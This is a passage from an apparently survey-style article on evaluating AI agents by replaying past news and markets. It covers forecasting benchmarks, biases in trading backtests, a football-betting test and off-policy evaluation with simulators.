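One of the 24 was about a Nigerian university union that had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October 2025. The question was whether it would call a new national strike, lasting at least a week, before the end of the year. Opus 4.6 gave this a 72% chance, and 75% when the researchers ran it again. It relied heavily on the union president's threat that the next strike would be "total". At the same press conference, the president had also said the union would meet again before deciding. The agent noted this during its research but left it out of its final reasoning. FutureSearch's combined system gave the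 strike a 30% chance, citing progress in the negotiations and the approaching Christmas break. The union made a deal and didn't strike.

In another case, Opus 4.6 gave a Brazilian recycling bill a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of 2025. The agent ran 17 searches about the bill's number and its progress through parliament, but none of them mentioned COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. The summit was key evidence because it gave the government a reason to want the bill passed quickly. The house approved the bill twelve days before the summit. On a second run the agent did come across the summit but gave it too little weight, raising its estimate only to 35%.

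Possible errors in the forecast were among the three most prominent themes in 37.8% of the combined system's explanations, compared with less than 10% of each single-model agent's. But a language model ranked the themes, and the combined system writes its explanations in a more structured format, so the difference doesn't prove that looking for possible mistakes caused the better forecasts.

Reviewing only inaccurate forecasts also misses those that were right for poor reasons. In Proof of Time, a judging model reviewed the runs that ended in a correct answer and noted luck or guessing in 43.1% of them. To address this, *WorldReasoner* (2026) scores an agent's evidence and reasoning separately from the outcome.

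### Forecasting through three months of news

FutureSim tests whether an agent can keep many forecasts up to date. The agent starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 open questions, which resolve between 1 January and 28 March 2026. Goel and colleagues based the questions on Al Jazeera articles and gave no answer options. For example, to forecast who will become Nepal's prime minister, the agent has to think of the candidates itself and can give probabilities for up to five.

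The environment itself provides only two actions, submitting a forecast and moving to the next day. Between these actions, the agent can search more than seven million news articles, write notes and run programs. When a question resolves, the agent sees the answer and its score. A full run took from about 500 to more than 4,000 tool calls, depending on the model.

The score for a question is

S = 1 − Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)².

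The sum covers every answer the agent named, plus the correct answer if the agent didn't name it. pᵢ is the probability the agent gave to answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Higher scores are better. An agent that puts 60% on the right answer and 30% on one wrong answer scores 1 − (0.6 − 1)² − 0.3² = 0.75. An agent that makes no forecast scores 0, and one that puts 100% on a wrong answer scores −1.

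Goel and colleagues published one of GPT 5.5's forecasts on the Nepal question. The forecast gave Balendra Shah, who did become prime minister, a 34% chance and four other people between 5% and 18% each. It scores about 0.51.

A negative average score is a sign of poor calibration, not just a lack of knowledge. An agent that names one answer per question and is right 20% of the time averages 0.04 if it gives each answer a 20% chance. The same answers average −0.05 if it gives each a 50% chance.

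GPT 5.5, running in OpenAI's coding-agent program Codex, did best, and its top answer was correct for about 25% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 came second. The other three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus, had negative scores in their standard set-ups, so they would have done better by making no forecasts. All five models date from spring 2026 or earlier. Goel and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard by removing any that a model could answer confidently from news up to June 2025. When they tested the four strongest models in an improved set-up, all four gave a wrong top answer to 229 of the 330 questions.

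Even GPT 5.5 was overconfident. It gave its top answer at least a 50% chance on 27.4% of the questions it got wrong, or about 68 questions. It got only about 82 questions right, so even if it was that confident in all of them, only about 55% of the answers it rated at 50% or higher would have been correct.

Caution alone didn't help much. GLM 5.1 was rarely confident in a wrong answer, but it revised its forecasts less than any other model and did poorly. Qwen made forecasts on only 36.7% of the questions. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped ahead day by day, until the researchers added instructions that encouraged updates.

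Some of the questions had markets on Polymarket. GPT 5.5 predicted the winners of the Super Bowl and Portugal's presidential runoff more accurately than the market, but was much less accurate than the market on the Grammys and a British by-election.

### Do agents revise their forecasts well?

GPT 5.5 made use of the daily news. When Goel and colleagues stopped adding new articles after the first day, its final accuracy was 17.9% instead of 24.8%. But when they asked it each question separately, one day before the answer became known, it got 31.2% right. It had access to the same news in both cases, so it answered about 21 fewer questions correctly after following the news for three months than when asked each question separately.

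An agent starting fresh chose the right top answer more often. This may be because it had no earlier forecast to hold it back, or because it could give each question its full attention instead of dividing its effort among hundreds. But it spread its probabilities poorly, so its skill score didn't improve significantly.

Another experiment directly tested whether agents hold on to bad forecasts. All five models began with Qwen's weak initial forecasts and then followed the news as usual. GPT 5.5, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek improved by similar amounts. But none of the five reached zero, the score for making no forecasts, even though they kept receiving feedback from the environment that their forecasts were scoring below zero.

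Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents were anchored to their initial forecasts. However, the instructions told agents not to redo a forecast from scratch unless they found specific new evidence, so an agent that followed them would keep a bad forecast when it found none. The experiment shows that the set-up as a whole recovers badly from a poor initial forecast, but it can't show how much of that is due to the model.

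#### Notes, search and set-up

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so over three months it has to rely on notes. Goel and colleagues tested three models without letting them save notes, and all three did worse. With notes, agents that found little of use in their searches often kept a reasonable earlier estimate instead of jumping to a new theory. But notes sometimes did harm, because agents treated their own earlier guesses as established facts.

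Tao and colleagues tested shorter periods and found that keeping notes helped less. Their agents forecast each question two to seven times, two days apart, and notes mainly made the forecasts steadier. Keeping notes worked about as well as rereading all the earlier evidence and needed half as much input text.

In FutureSim, an agent that could search repeatedly was about twice as accurate as one that got only the results of a single search for the question's title. Longer reasoning also helped GPT 5.5, up to the second-highest setting. With reasoning turned off, its skill score was extremely poor but its accuracy suffered less, so the model seems to use much of its reasoning to decide how confident to be.

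The program around the model, often called a harness, also made a large difference. Goel and colleagues built one that shows the agent how much text it can still take in, keeps separate notes on each question, and makes the agent update its notes before the day ends. In this harness, the open models' scores rose from negative to positive, and Opus 4.6 was better calibrated than in Claude Code, its usual program. A low score in a long replay can therefore reflect a poor harness as well as poor judgment.

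### Choosing when to look

In FutureSim the agent gets a turn every day. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that also have to decide when to wake up. Its eight tasks replay news, market data and Reddit posts from March 2026 onwards and last two weeks to two months. Each agent has a fixed budget, so it can't stay awake the whole time.

Jin and colleagues compared three ways of deciding when to wake:

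- **Sleep:** the agent chooses how long to sleep each time it finishes.
- **Watcher:** the agent writes a small program that watches for something, such as a keyword in the headlines, and wakes it.
- **Schedule:** the agent wakes at fixed times and can add others.

The table has the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheaper models from 2026. Each task has its own scoring method, but a perfect score is always 100.

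| Task | Sleep | Watcher | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of sudden moves in prediction markets | 11.2 | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| Keep forecasts up to date on 60 questions | 15.0 | 31.7 | 7.0 |
| Notice when the news has settled a question | 20.0 | 17.6 | 17.1 |
| Spot Reddit posts that will become popular | 43.3 | 38.2 | 41.9 |
| Send a daily list of popular posts | 98.9 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Report prices every hour | 68.2 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
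| Record company filings before the market opens | 10.0 | 76.2 | 61.4 |
| Meet a broker's deadlines | 76.2 | 49.4 | 68.3 |

For company filings, letting the agent choose when to sleep worked badly because it sometimes slept through whole days. A fixed schedule prevented that, but it made forecasts worse across the eight models tested. Agents woke most often on a fixed schedule, and they kept moving their probabilities closer to 0% or 100% until many were confidently wrong.

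When Goel and colleagues stopped adding news in FutureSim, the agent kept revising its forecasts, became more confident without new evidence, and ended with a negative score. Human forecasters who update often tend to be more accurate, but these agents seem to treat another look at the same evidence as further support.

Good timing can also depend on knowing when news is due. One market was on whether the US Federal Reserve would make no rate cuts in 2026, and its price fell suddenly at 13:41 on 6 March after a jobs report. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra anticipated the report, set itself to wake at 13:40 and correctly predicted a fall. It could choose that time without predicting the report's contents. In a scheduled run, Luna woke at 12:05 and predicted a rise. Agents planned around the report in only four runs across the two models.

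#### The same agent, run again

For every task, the largest source of variation was the difference between repeated runs of the same model with the same wake-up method. Among the five strongest models on the forecasting task, scores typically varied by about 16 points between such runs. Some of this variation is chance, since only 35 of the questions resolved during the month, and some comes from early choices that affect the rest of the run.

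On the Reddit task, agents that chose their own sleep times usually picked an interval at the start and kept to it. One run of Qwen-3.7-plus woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5, while another woke every six hours and scored 38. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its daily lists normally for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to send all the remaining lists on the last day.

Single forecasts also vary, but the variation tends to average out over many questions. When Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 hard questions, its forecasts fell on both sides of 50% for 75 of them. Yet two complete runs over 1,367 questions both scored 0.130. A mistake on one question has no effect on the next, but in a replay, an agent that sleeps too long can miss everything that follows. One run of a long replay is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do the next time.

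#### Learning from hindsight

In two of the ReLiveGym tasks, the agent finds out within hours or a day whether it was right, so it can learn as it goes. Jin and colleagues tried two ways of using this feedback. One adds a daily record of the agent's past choices and their results to its notes. The other starts three copies of the agent, accepts each day's output only from the copy that has done best so far, and gradually drops the others.

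On the Reddit task, using three copies improved the average score in all six combinations of model and wake-up method, at about 1.6 times the cost. The daily record improved it in five of the six. Its average gain was slightly larger, about 8 points compared with 7, but it lowered Luna's score from 43.3 to 37.0 when the agent chose its own sleep times. Each combination had only three to six runs, and results varied widely between runs, so any individual gain could be due to chance. Neither method consistently improved warnings of market moves.

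The researchers also had a second model rewrite the agent's program every three days, after showing it which market moves the agent had caught and missed. When the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol did the rewriting, the average score rose from 11.2 to 13.3, though the results varied too much across three runs to be sure of an improvement. Sol added a second review of each proposed warning and adjusted how strict it was as results came in. When Luna did the rewriting, the score fell to 7.3. Luna had replaced much of the agent's judgment with fixed rules, including a list of 45 words that could justify a warning and 47 exceptions copied from headlines about earlier market moves. Those rules fitted the earlier events but didn't work on the next three days of news.

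## What do tests in replayed markets show?

In most replays, agents only make forecasts, but in a market replay they also trade on them at past prices, and their score is the money they make or lose. Profit is easy to compute, but it depends heavily on luck and on how the builder sets up the replay.

### How a market replay works

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replays three periods of the US stock market: 2020, 2022, and January to November 2026. An agent starts with $100,000 and can hold shares in up to ten of 56 large companies. It makes decisions every fifth trading day:

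1. After the market closes, the program shows the agent recent price movements, its current holdings and headlines published before the close.
2. The agent replies with a list of purchases and sales.
3. The program carries out the orders at the next day's opening price, because nobody can trade at a closing price after seeing it.
4. It charges 0.05% per trade plus a tenth of the overnight price change, and more for orders that are large compared with the usual trading volume.

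The charge for large orders stands in for the agent's effect on prices, since its trades can't change recorded prices. Replays of other markets need different rules. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) replays the Chinese stock market, where investors can't sell shares on the day they buy them, and charges 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales.

The simplest score is the total return, the percentage change in the portfolio's value. The Sharpe ratio also takes risk into account:

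Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on cash) / volatility.

Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns. If a portfolio earns 12% a year on average with a volatility of 16%, and cash earns 4%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.5.

### Why replayed profits are often too high

The most obvious problem is that a test can use information from after the time of the trade. Wang tested a simple rule on the 2026 data: buy a share for a day after good earnings news, and bet against it after bad news. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 counts as known at the 16:00 close. With this error, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang used publication times and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close.

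The choice of companies can also introduce hindsight. Wang's 56 companies are today's large ones, so the list leaves out companies that have since shrunk or failed. An equal investment in all 56 gained 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 17.2%. An agent picking at random from the list would probably have beaten the index easily.

Some replays leave out trading costs. One of them, *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), tested 13 models on 20 large US companies from March to June 2025, after the main models' knowledge cutoffs. Buying and holding all 20 stocks returned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models beat this in the paper's results table, with returns of up to 2.5%, although its abstract reports that most models struggled to do so. If trading had cost 0.1% of the amount traded, a lead of two percentage points would have disappeared once an agent had traded 20 times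 the value of its portfolio.

The same agents can look skilled if the test period is favourable. When Chen and colleagues tried other dates, every agent did worse than a buy-and-hold strategy from January to April 2025, when prices fell, but beat it from May to August, when prices rose. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, moved from last place in the first period to first place in the second.

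### The best of 100 strategies with no skill

Even with perfect data and realistic costs, a developer can get an impressive result by trying many strategies and reporting the best. Suppose a strategy has no skill, so its true Sharpe ratio is 0. Over a year of about 252 trading days, its average daily return has a standard error of σ/√252, where σ is the daily volatility. Dividing by σ gives a standard error of 1/√252 for the daily Sharpe ratio. Multiplying by √252 to annualize it shows that the measured annual Sharpe ratio varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.

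If a developer tests 100 such strategies, and their results are independent and roughly normally distributed, the best one will show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on average. There is a 90% chance that at least one exceeds 2. In a new year, that same strategy's expected Sharpe ratio is 0.

| Strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Expected best, four years of data |
|---|---|---|
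| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Real trials are rarely independent. A hundred versions of one strategy make many of the same trades, so their best result will usually be less extreme than the best of a hundred independent trials. But developers may undercount their trials by leaving out some changes of prompt, model, stock list or date range.

Wang's results fit this estimate of the noise. Across 26 runs, the typical 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio was 3.9 wide, or about two on either side. Language models add more luck because they sample their answers. Two runs of the same model on the same days ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in 2026 differed by only 8.7 points.

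### Longer and stricter tests

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two well-known trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, which had originally been tested on five or six stocks over about six months. FinMem's developers had reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023, when the share price fell 20.5%. In the new study, FinMem gained 5.3% with GPT-4o and 19.9% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

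The researchers then built FINSABER, a replay of 2004 to 2024 that covers more than 100 stocks. At each stage it picks from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock market. With five randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Both agents took too little risk in years when the market rose strongly and too much when it fell sharply. The underlying models had probably read about most of these years in training, which should have helped them, so their poor results are more convincing than good ones would have been.

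Wang's study covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, though not the strongest of 2026. It splits each return into two parts. One comes from exposure, such as holding shares while the whole market rises or favouring fast-growing companies. The rest, called alpha, is what skill in choosing shares would produce. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run.

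One run is too short to rule out a modest alpha, so Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to random stocks from the same industry on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. Agents favoured companies with good news, but the news scores had almost no relation to returns over the next five days. The two models tested without headlines earned no less than they did with them. A simple rule that followed price trends made more money than any agent.

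The agents were better at following instructions. Wang told one of them, based on GPT-5.6 Luna, to keep 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The share in stocks fell by 30 percentage points, and the agent's largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points.

### Returns before and after the knowledge cutoff

If an agent's profits come from memory, they should shrink when it trades in a period after its model's knowledge cutoff. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) tested this with five agents running on GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023. It compared the middle two quarters of 2021 with the second half of 2024. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in each period, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower. In another test, the researchers changed the prices and news that the agents saw, and 69%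 to 82% of predictions stayed the same. That is consistent with reliance on memory, but an agent that makes little use of its inputs would produce the same result.

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) made a similar comparison on five large technology companies. It also included Pitinf, a group of dated models that a company sells for backtesting, with training data that stops in January 2020. The table shows returns relative to buying and holding the five shares, in percentage points.

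| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, a dated model | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The ordinary models lost their advantage and the dated model didn't, as we would expect from memory leakage. But random trading, which has no memory, also did 10.3 points worse in the second period, so some of the ordinary models' decline could come from differences in the market between the two periods. The comparison covers only five shares and two half-years, which is too little data to tell how much.

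Li, Li and Cong (2026) found no such drop in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, which tested models' forecasts on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without search tools. Four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.196 to 0.220 on questions resolved by the end of 2024, and slightly better scores, 0.183 to 0.192, on those resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards. However, three of the four had cutoffs in July 2025 or later, so they may have known some of the later outcomes too. Memory may also matter less for a varied set of market questions than for the share prices of famous companies, which Lopez-Lira and colleagues found GPT-4o recalled especially well.

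### Trading on live prices

In live tests, models can't remember the outcomes from their training data. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models manage simulated portfolios at live prices for 50 trading days between August and October 2025. All 21 made money on US stocks, with returns between 1.8% and 6.3%, but 17 lost money on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the best return on stocks and lost 33.7% on Polymarket. Success in one market had almost no correlation with success in the other.

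Fifty days is a very short test. By the calculation above, the measured annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill has a standard deviation of about 2.2 over that period. The highest Sharpe ratio on stocks was 2.6, so even that result isn't clearly different from luck.

Yu and colleagues argue that the agents weren't guessing, because applying their decisions several days late reduced returns. This holds for Polymarket, where the reduction reached about 2%. On stocks, a two-day delay made almost no difference, which suggests that the timing of those decisions added little.

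*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports on 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. A second group traded at live prices from June to August, mostly with simulated money. Neither group showed an ability to predict which way prices would move, and the second lost money and did worse than its benchmark of ordinary retail traders. These agents and markets differ from those in the replays, so the results can't show how much of the profit in a particular replay would carry over to live trading.

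### Betting through a football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can manage risk over a long run of decisions. Each agent bets its way through the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. It starts with match results going back to 1993, detailed player statistics and past odds. On each of 120 matchdays, it sees the bookmakers' odds, can write programs to estimate the chances of each outcome, and places its bets. The environment then settles the bets and adds the new results to the agent's data. The agent has to bet every matchday, but it can stake as little as a penny.

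The environment's name comes from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to stake:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r.

Here f is the fraction of the bankroll to stake, p is the probability of winning, and r is the profit per pound staked if the bet wins. If the estimates are right, this stake makes the bankroll grow fastest in the long run.

If an agent's estimates are too optimistic, following the Kelly formula can be ruinous. Suppose a winning bet pays a profit of £1.50 per pound staked, and the agent thinks it has a 45% chance of winning. Under the formula, it should stake 8.3% of its bankroll. If the true chance is 40%, the bet breaks even on average, but the bankroll tends to shrink because two gains of 12.5% don't make up for three losses of 8.3%. After 200 such bets, a typical bankroll would be down to 36% of its starting value. Staking a quarter of the Kelly amount would leave about 94%,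 which is one reason professional gamblers often stake only a fraction of it.

Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each. All five lost money on average.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
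| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor with no skill would expect to lose about 5% of all the money staked. The agents' probabilities were also less accurate than the market's on the bets they placed. This problem is common among bettors because they bet when they think an outcome is more likely than the odds imply, and those are often the matches where their estimates are most wrong.

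Many agents also failed to carry out their own plans. In seven runs, the agent wrote code for the Kelly formula and never used it to place a bet. One run ended after Kimi K2.5 accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. In eight runs, the agent declared the season finished while matches remained. Luton hadn't played in the top division since 1992, so the data contained none of its matches at that level. In 22 runs, the agent had no general method for handling newly promoted teams such as Luton.

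Agents that kept updating their methods lost 11.1% on average, while those that never did lost 70.0%. Stronger models were more likely to update, so their other abilities may explain part of the difference. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 research papers didn't improve its results.

The season had finished well before these models' training data ended, so memory should have helped them. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, then noted that it should rely on its statistical model instead. Grady and colleagues had told the agents to follow fixed rules and saw no sign of cheating. Hidden use of memory would have raised returns, so it can't explain the losses. All 25 runs cover the same season, though, so the size of the losses and the models' ranking could be different in another season.

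### When do models beat market prices?

A prediction market's price gives a probability, so researchers can compare it with a model's forecast without any trading. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, did this for ten models and 150 markets on the US exchange Kalshi. Each model forecast at five points in a market's life, with and without web search, and never saw the price. The score is

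skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score).

A positive score means the model beat the market. Claude Opus 4.5 with search did best, scoring +0.167 shortly after a market opened but −0.829 just before it closed. Three other models also beat the market at the start, but no model did at the end. Late scores look especially bad because the market's error is usually small by then. If the market's Brier score is 0.05, a model with a Brier score of 0.09 gets a skill score of −0.8.

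Models also did relatively well when the market was unsure. Seven of the ten beat the market when its price was between 40% and 60%, but all ten did much worse than the market when the price was below 10% or above 90%. When Claude disagreed with the market by more than 20 percentage points, it was closer to the outcome in 81% of the uncertain cases but only 20% of the near-certain ones. The paper gives no margins of error for these results.

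Lee and colleagues' explanation is that few people trade in a new market, so its price may miss public information that a model can find. But they relied on date-filtered search, which tends to leak more information from after the forecast date when that date is early. Such leaks can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 scored higher at the start without search (+0.125) than with it (+0.085).

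Memory is another possible explanation. The researchers required markets to close after October 2025, the latest of the models' stated cutoffs, but some markets opened up to 337 days before they closed, so some forecast dates may fall before the cutoffs. Any memory of later news would help most at the start, when the models beat the market.

### How much does profit reveal about judgment?

Profit measures how an agent's judgment compares with the market's. Grady and colleagues give a formula for this. Suppose the odds are fair, and an agent spreads its whole bankroll over the possible outcomes in proportion to its probabilities. Then

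expected growth = (market's distance from the truth) − (agent's distance from the truth),

where distance is a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For example, say an event has a true chance of 60% and the agent estimates 55%. If the market's price is 50%, the agent's bankroll grows by about 1.5% per bet. If the price is 59%, it shrinks by about 0.5%. The agent's judgment is the same in both cases. A loss in an efficient market is therefore compatible with good forecasting, and a profit in a badly priced one doesn't require it.

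Noise is a bigger obstacle. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1/√T after T years, so it would take about 16 years to show that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a ratio above zero. A replay restricted to dates after a model's knowledge cutoff usually covers less than one year. Repeating the run many times averages out the model's randomness but not the luck of that period.

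Scoring individual decisions, as Wang does, or recording the agent's probabilities and scoring them separately gets more information from the same period than profit and loss alone. Profit and loss are still useful for finding faults that don't show up in forecasts. An agent could have a good Brier score but never use its staking formula, or put nearly all its money on one match.

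## What can a replay say about actions that would have changed events?

Suppose that in January 2023 a bicycle maker decided not to start selling in Spain. Later, an agent in a replay reads what was public that January and recommends entering the market. We can't score this advice from the record, because it shows the firm's profits without a Spanish business, but not what the firm would have sold in Spain or whether rivals would have cut their prices in response.

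Each option in a decision has one possible outcome, here Y(enter) and Y(stay out), and the value of entering is the difference between them. The historical record contains only one of the two. A bigger archive or a better filter wouldn't provide the other, because nobody could report on a launch that never happened.

### When the record is enough

A replay can score an agent's forecast of how many electric bicycles Spaniards will buy in 2023 against the record, because the forecast doesn't affect the number. FutureSim, by Goel and colleagues, and ReLiveGym, by Jin and colleagues, both rely on this. A small share purchase nearly meets this condition because it barely moves the price, but an attempt to buy a tenth of a company would move it much more. Even a forecast can change events if people act on it, as when a prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank.

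Running a company, negotiating and setting policy all depend on how other people respond. If an agent opens a negotiation with a different offer from the recorded one, the recorded reply no longer fits, and by the third round the whole transcript may be irrelevant.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a recording stops applying. The experiment stopped recorded runs of AI agents fixing software bugs 30% of the way through, rebuilt the state of the computer at that point, and let either the same model or a different one continue. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, it followed the recording for an average of 8% of the remaining steps, compared with 74% when the stronger model continued. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, it followed the recording for 3%, compared with 27% when the weaker model continued.

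The comparison required commands to match exactly, so some of the differences may have been harmless. But Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the second model's earlier recording of the task. The method missed all three switches that led to success and predicted two successes that didn't happen. There were only five such cases because the models could solve almost none of the tasks.

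For the bicycle maker, the same mistake would be to let the agent enter Spain in January and then show it the firm's real accounts for June, even though the real firm had stayed out of Spain.

### Reweighting recorded decisions

With many records, it is sometimes possible to estimate how a different way of choosing would have done. This is off-policy evaluation, where a policy is any rule for choosing actions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) gives the basic estimate of a new policy's value:

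V = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ.

N is the number of records, Rₙ is the result in record n, and wₙ is the weight of that record. For a record with H decisions, the weight is a product of H ratios:

wₙ = ∏ new(aₜ | sₜ) / old(aₜ | sₜ), for t = 1 to H.

Each ratio is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action aₜ in situation sₜ, divided by the old policy's probability of taking it.

Suppose 100 similar bicycle makers chose whether to enter the Spanish market. Twenty entered and made an average of £3 million there, while the other 80 stayed out and made nothing there. When evaluating a policy of always entering, each entrant has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and every other firm has a weight of 0. The estimate is (20 × 5 × £3 million)/100 = £3 million per firm. For a policy of entering half the time, the weights are 2.5 for entrants and 0.625 for the others, and the estimate is £1.5 million.

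Reweighting works only if the record includes everything that affected both the choice and the result. If the 20 firms entered because they already knew Spanish dealers, and the dealers aren't in the record, the £3 million estimate is too high for the other firms. If no firm entered, there are no results to reweight.

Long horizons make the problem much worse. After entering, a firm has to set prices, hire staff, respond to rivals and perhaps decide when to leave. Suppose there are ten decisions, and the new policy matches the recorded choice half the time at each one. Only (1/2)¹⁰ of the records, or 1 in 1,024, would match on all ten decisions. Even with 10,000 firms, the estimate would depend on about ten of them.

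*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error of a standard version of the method can grow in proportion to 2ᴴ. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes avoiding the long product by comparing how often the two policies reach each situation. However, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) that estimators designed to reduce variance don't always do so over a finite number of steps.

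Language-model agents add another difficulty because their actions are free text. Gonuguntla notes that the old agent would almost never have written most of what the new one writes, so the records don't cover the new agent's actions. A developer can instead sort actions into a few types. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this for a health coach, considering only the tool and style it chose in each turn. The paper doesn't claim an unbiased estimate of the coach's long-term value. With enough comparable firms, a similar evaluation could score the bicycle makers' choice to enter, but not the years of management that followed.

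### Using only decisions that someone made

A replay can also be limited to choices with known results. If another bicycle maker entered Spain in 2023, an agent placed before the launch can forecast its sales, and we can score the forecast against the record. This tests knowledge that our firm needs. But companies usually enter markets where they expect to do well, so these questions include few of the bad plans that managers rejected.

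Random choices remove this bias. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested ways of choosing news stories for Yahoo's front page. The method goes through a log of past visits and keeps only those where the new system would have picked the story the visitor saw. If the old system picked stories at random, the remaining visits are a fair sample of how visitors would respond to the new one. The results proved accurate when compared with live tests. The method suits news stories because each choice gets a quick response and there are a great many visits. It is poorly suited to decisions such as which market to enter, because few firms choose their markets at random and none does so thousands of times.

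Occasionally, circumstances make a choice close to random. Economists call this a natural experiment. Suppose Spain required a licence to sell electric bicycles and drew lots to give ten licences to 40 applicants. Winners and losers would be alike on average, so the difference in their later profits would estimate the value of a licence. An agent could forecast that difference and be scored on its accuracy.

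The score would be noisy, though. Say the winners made £4 million on average and the losers £1 million, with a standard deviation of £6 million in each group. The estimated difference is £3 million, with a standard error of about £2.2 million. We could hardly tell from these data whether an agent that forecast £1 million did better than one that forecast £5 million. The estimate is also an average over all applicants, so it doesn't show whether entering was right for our bicycle maker. And since such lotteries are rare, a replay that used only natural experiments would leave out most strategic decisions.

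### Filling the gap with a simulator

A simulator can produce a result for an option that nobody tried. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) learns a model of the environment from recordings and runs the new agent inside it, so it needs no weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method that stays closer to what happened by inferring the chance events behind a recorded history, holding them fixed, and rerunning the history with different decisions. For the bicycle maker, this would mean keeping 2023's fuel prices and weather and changing only the choice to enter. The result still depends on the model's assumptions about how customers and rivals would react, which the firm's own record can't test.

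*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Env, which builds a simulator from recorded interactions without access to the original system. A language model first turns the recordings into a reference book of possible actions, examples and general rules. When the agent acts, a second model uses the reference book to propose the environment's response and any lasting changes, such as a deleted file. A program checks the changes against the rules and stores them, so the file is still missing ten turns later.

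The researchers tested Trace2Env on two text games, ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (science experiments). They compared it with a language model given only a prompt to act as the game. An agent played each task inside the simulator, and the researchers then repeated its actions in the real game.

| Game and simulator | Success when playing the real game | Success inside the simulator | Success when repeating the simulated actions in the real game |
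|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

Dividing the last column by the first gives a measure of consistency. For Trace2Env it is 0.914 in ALFWorld and 0.706 in SciWorld, compared with 0.032 and 0.529 for the prompted model.

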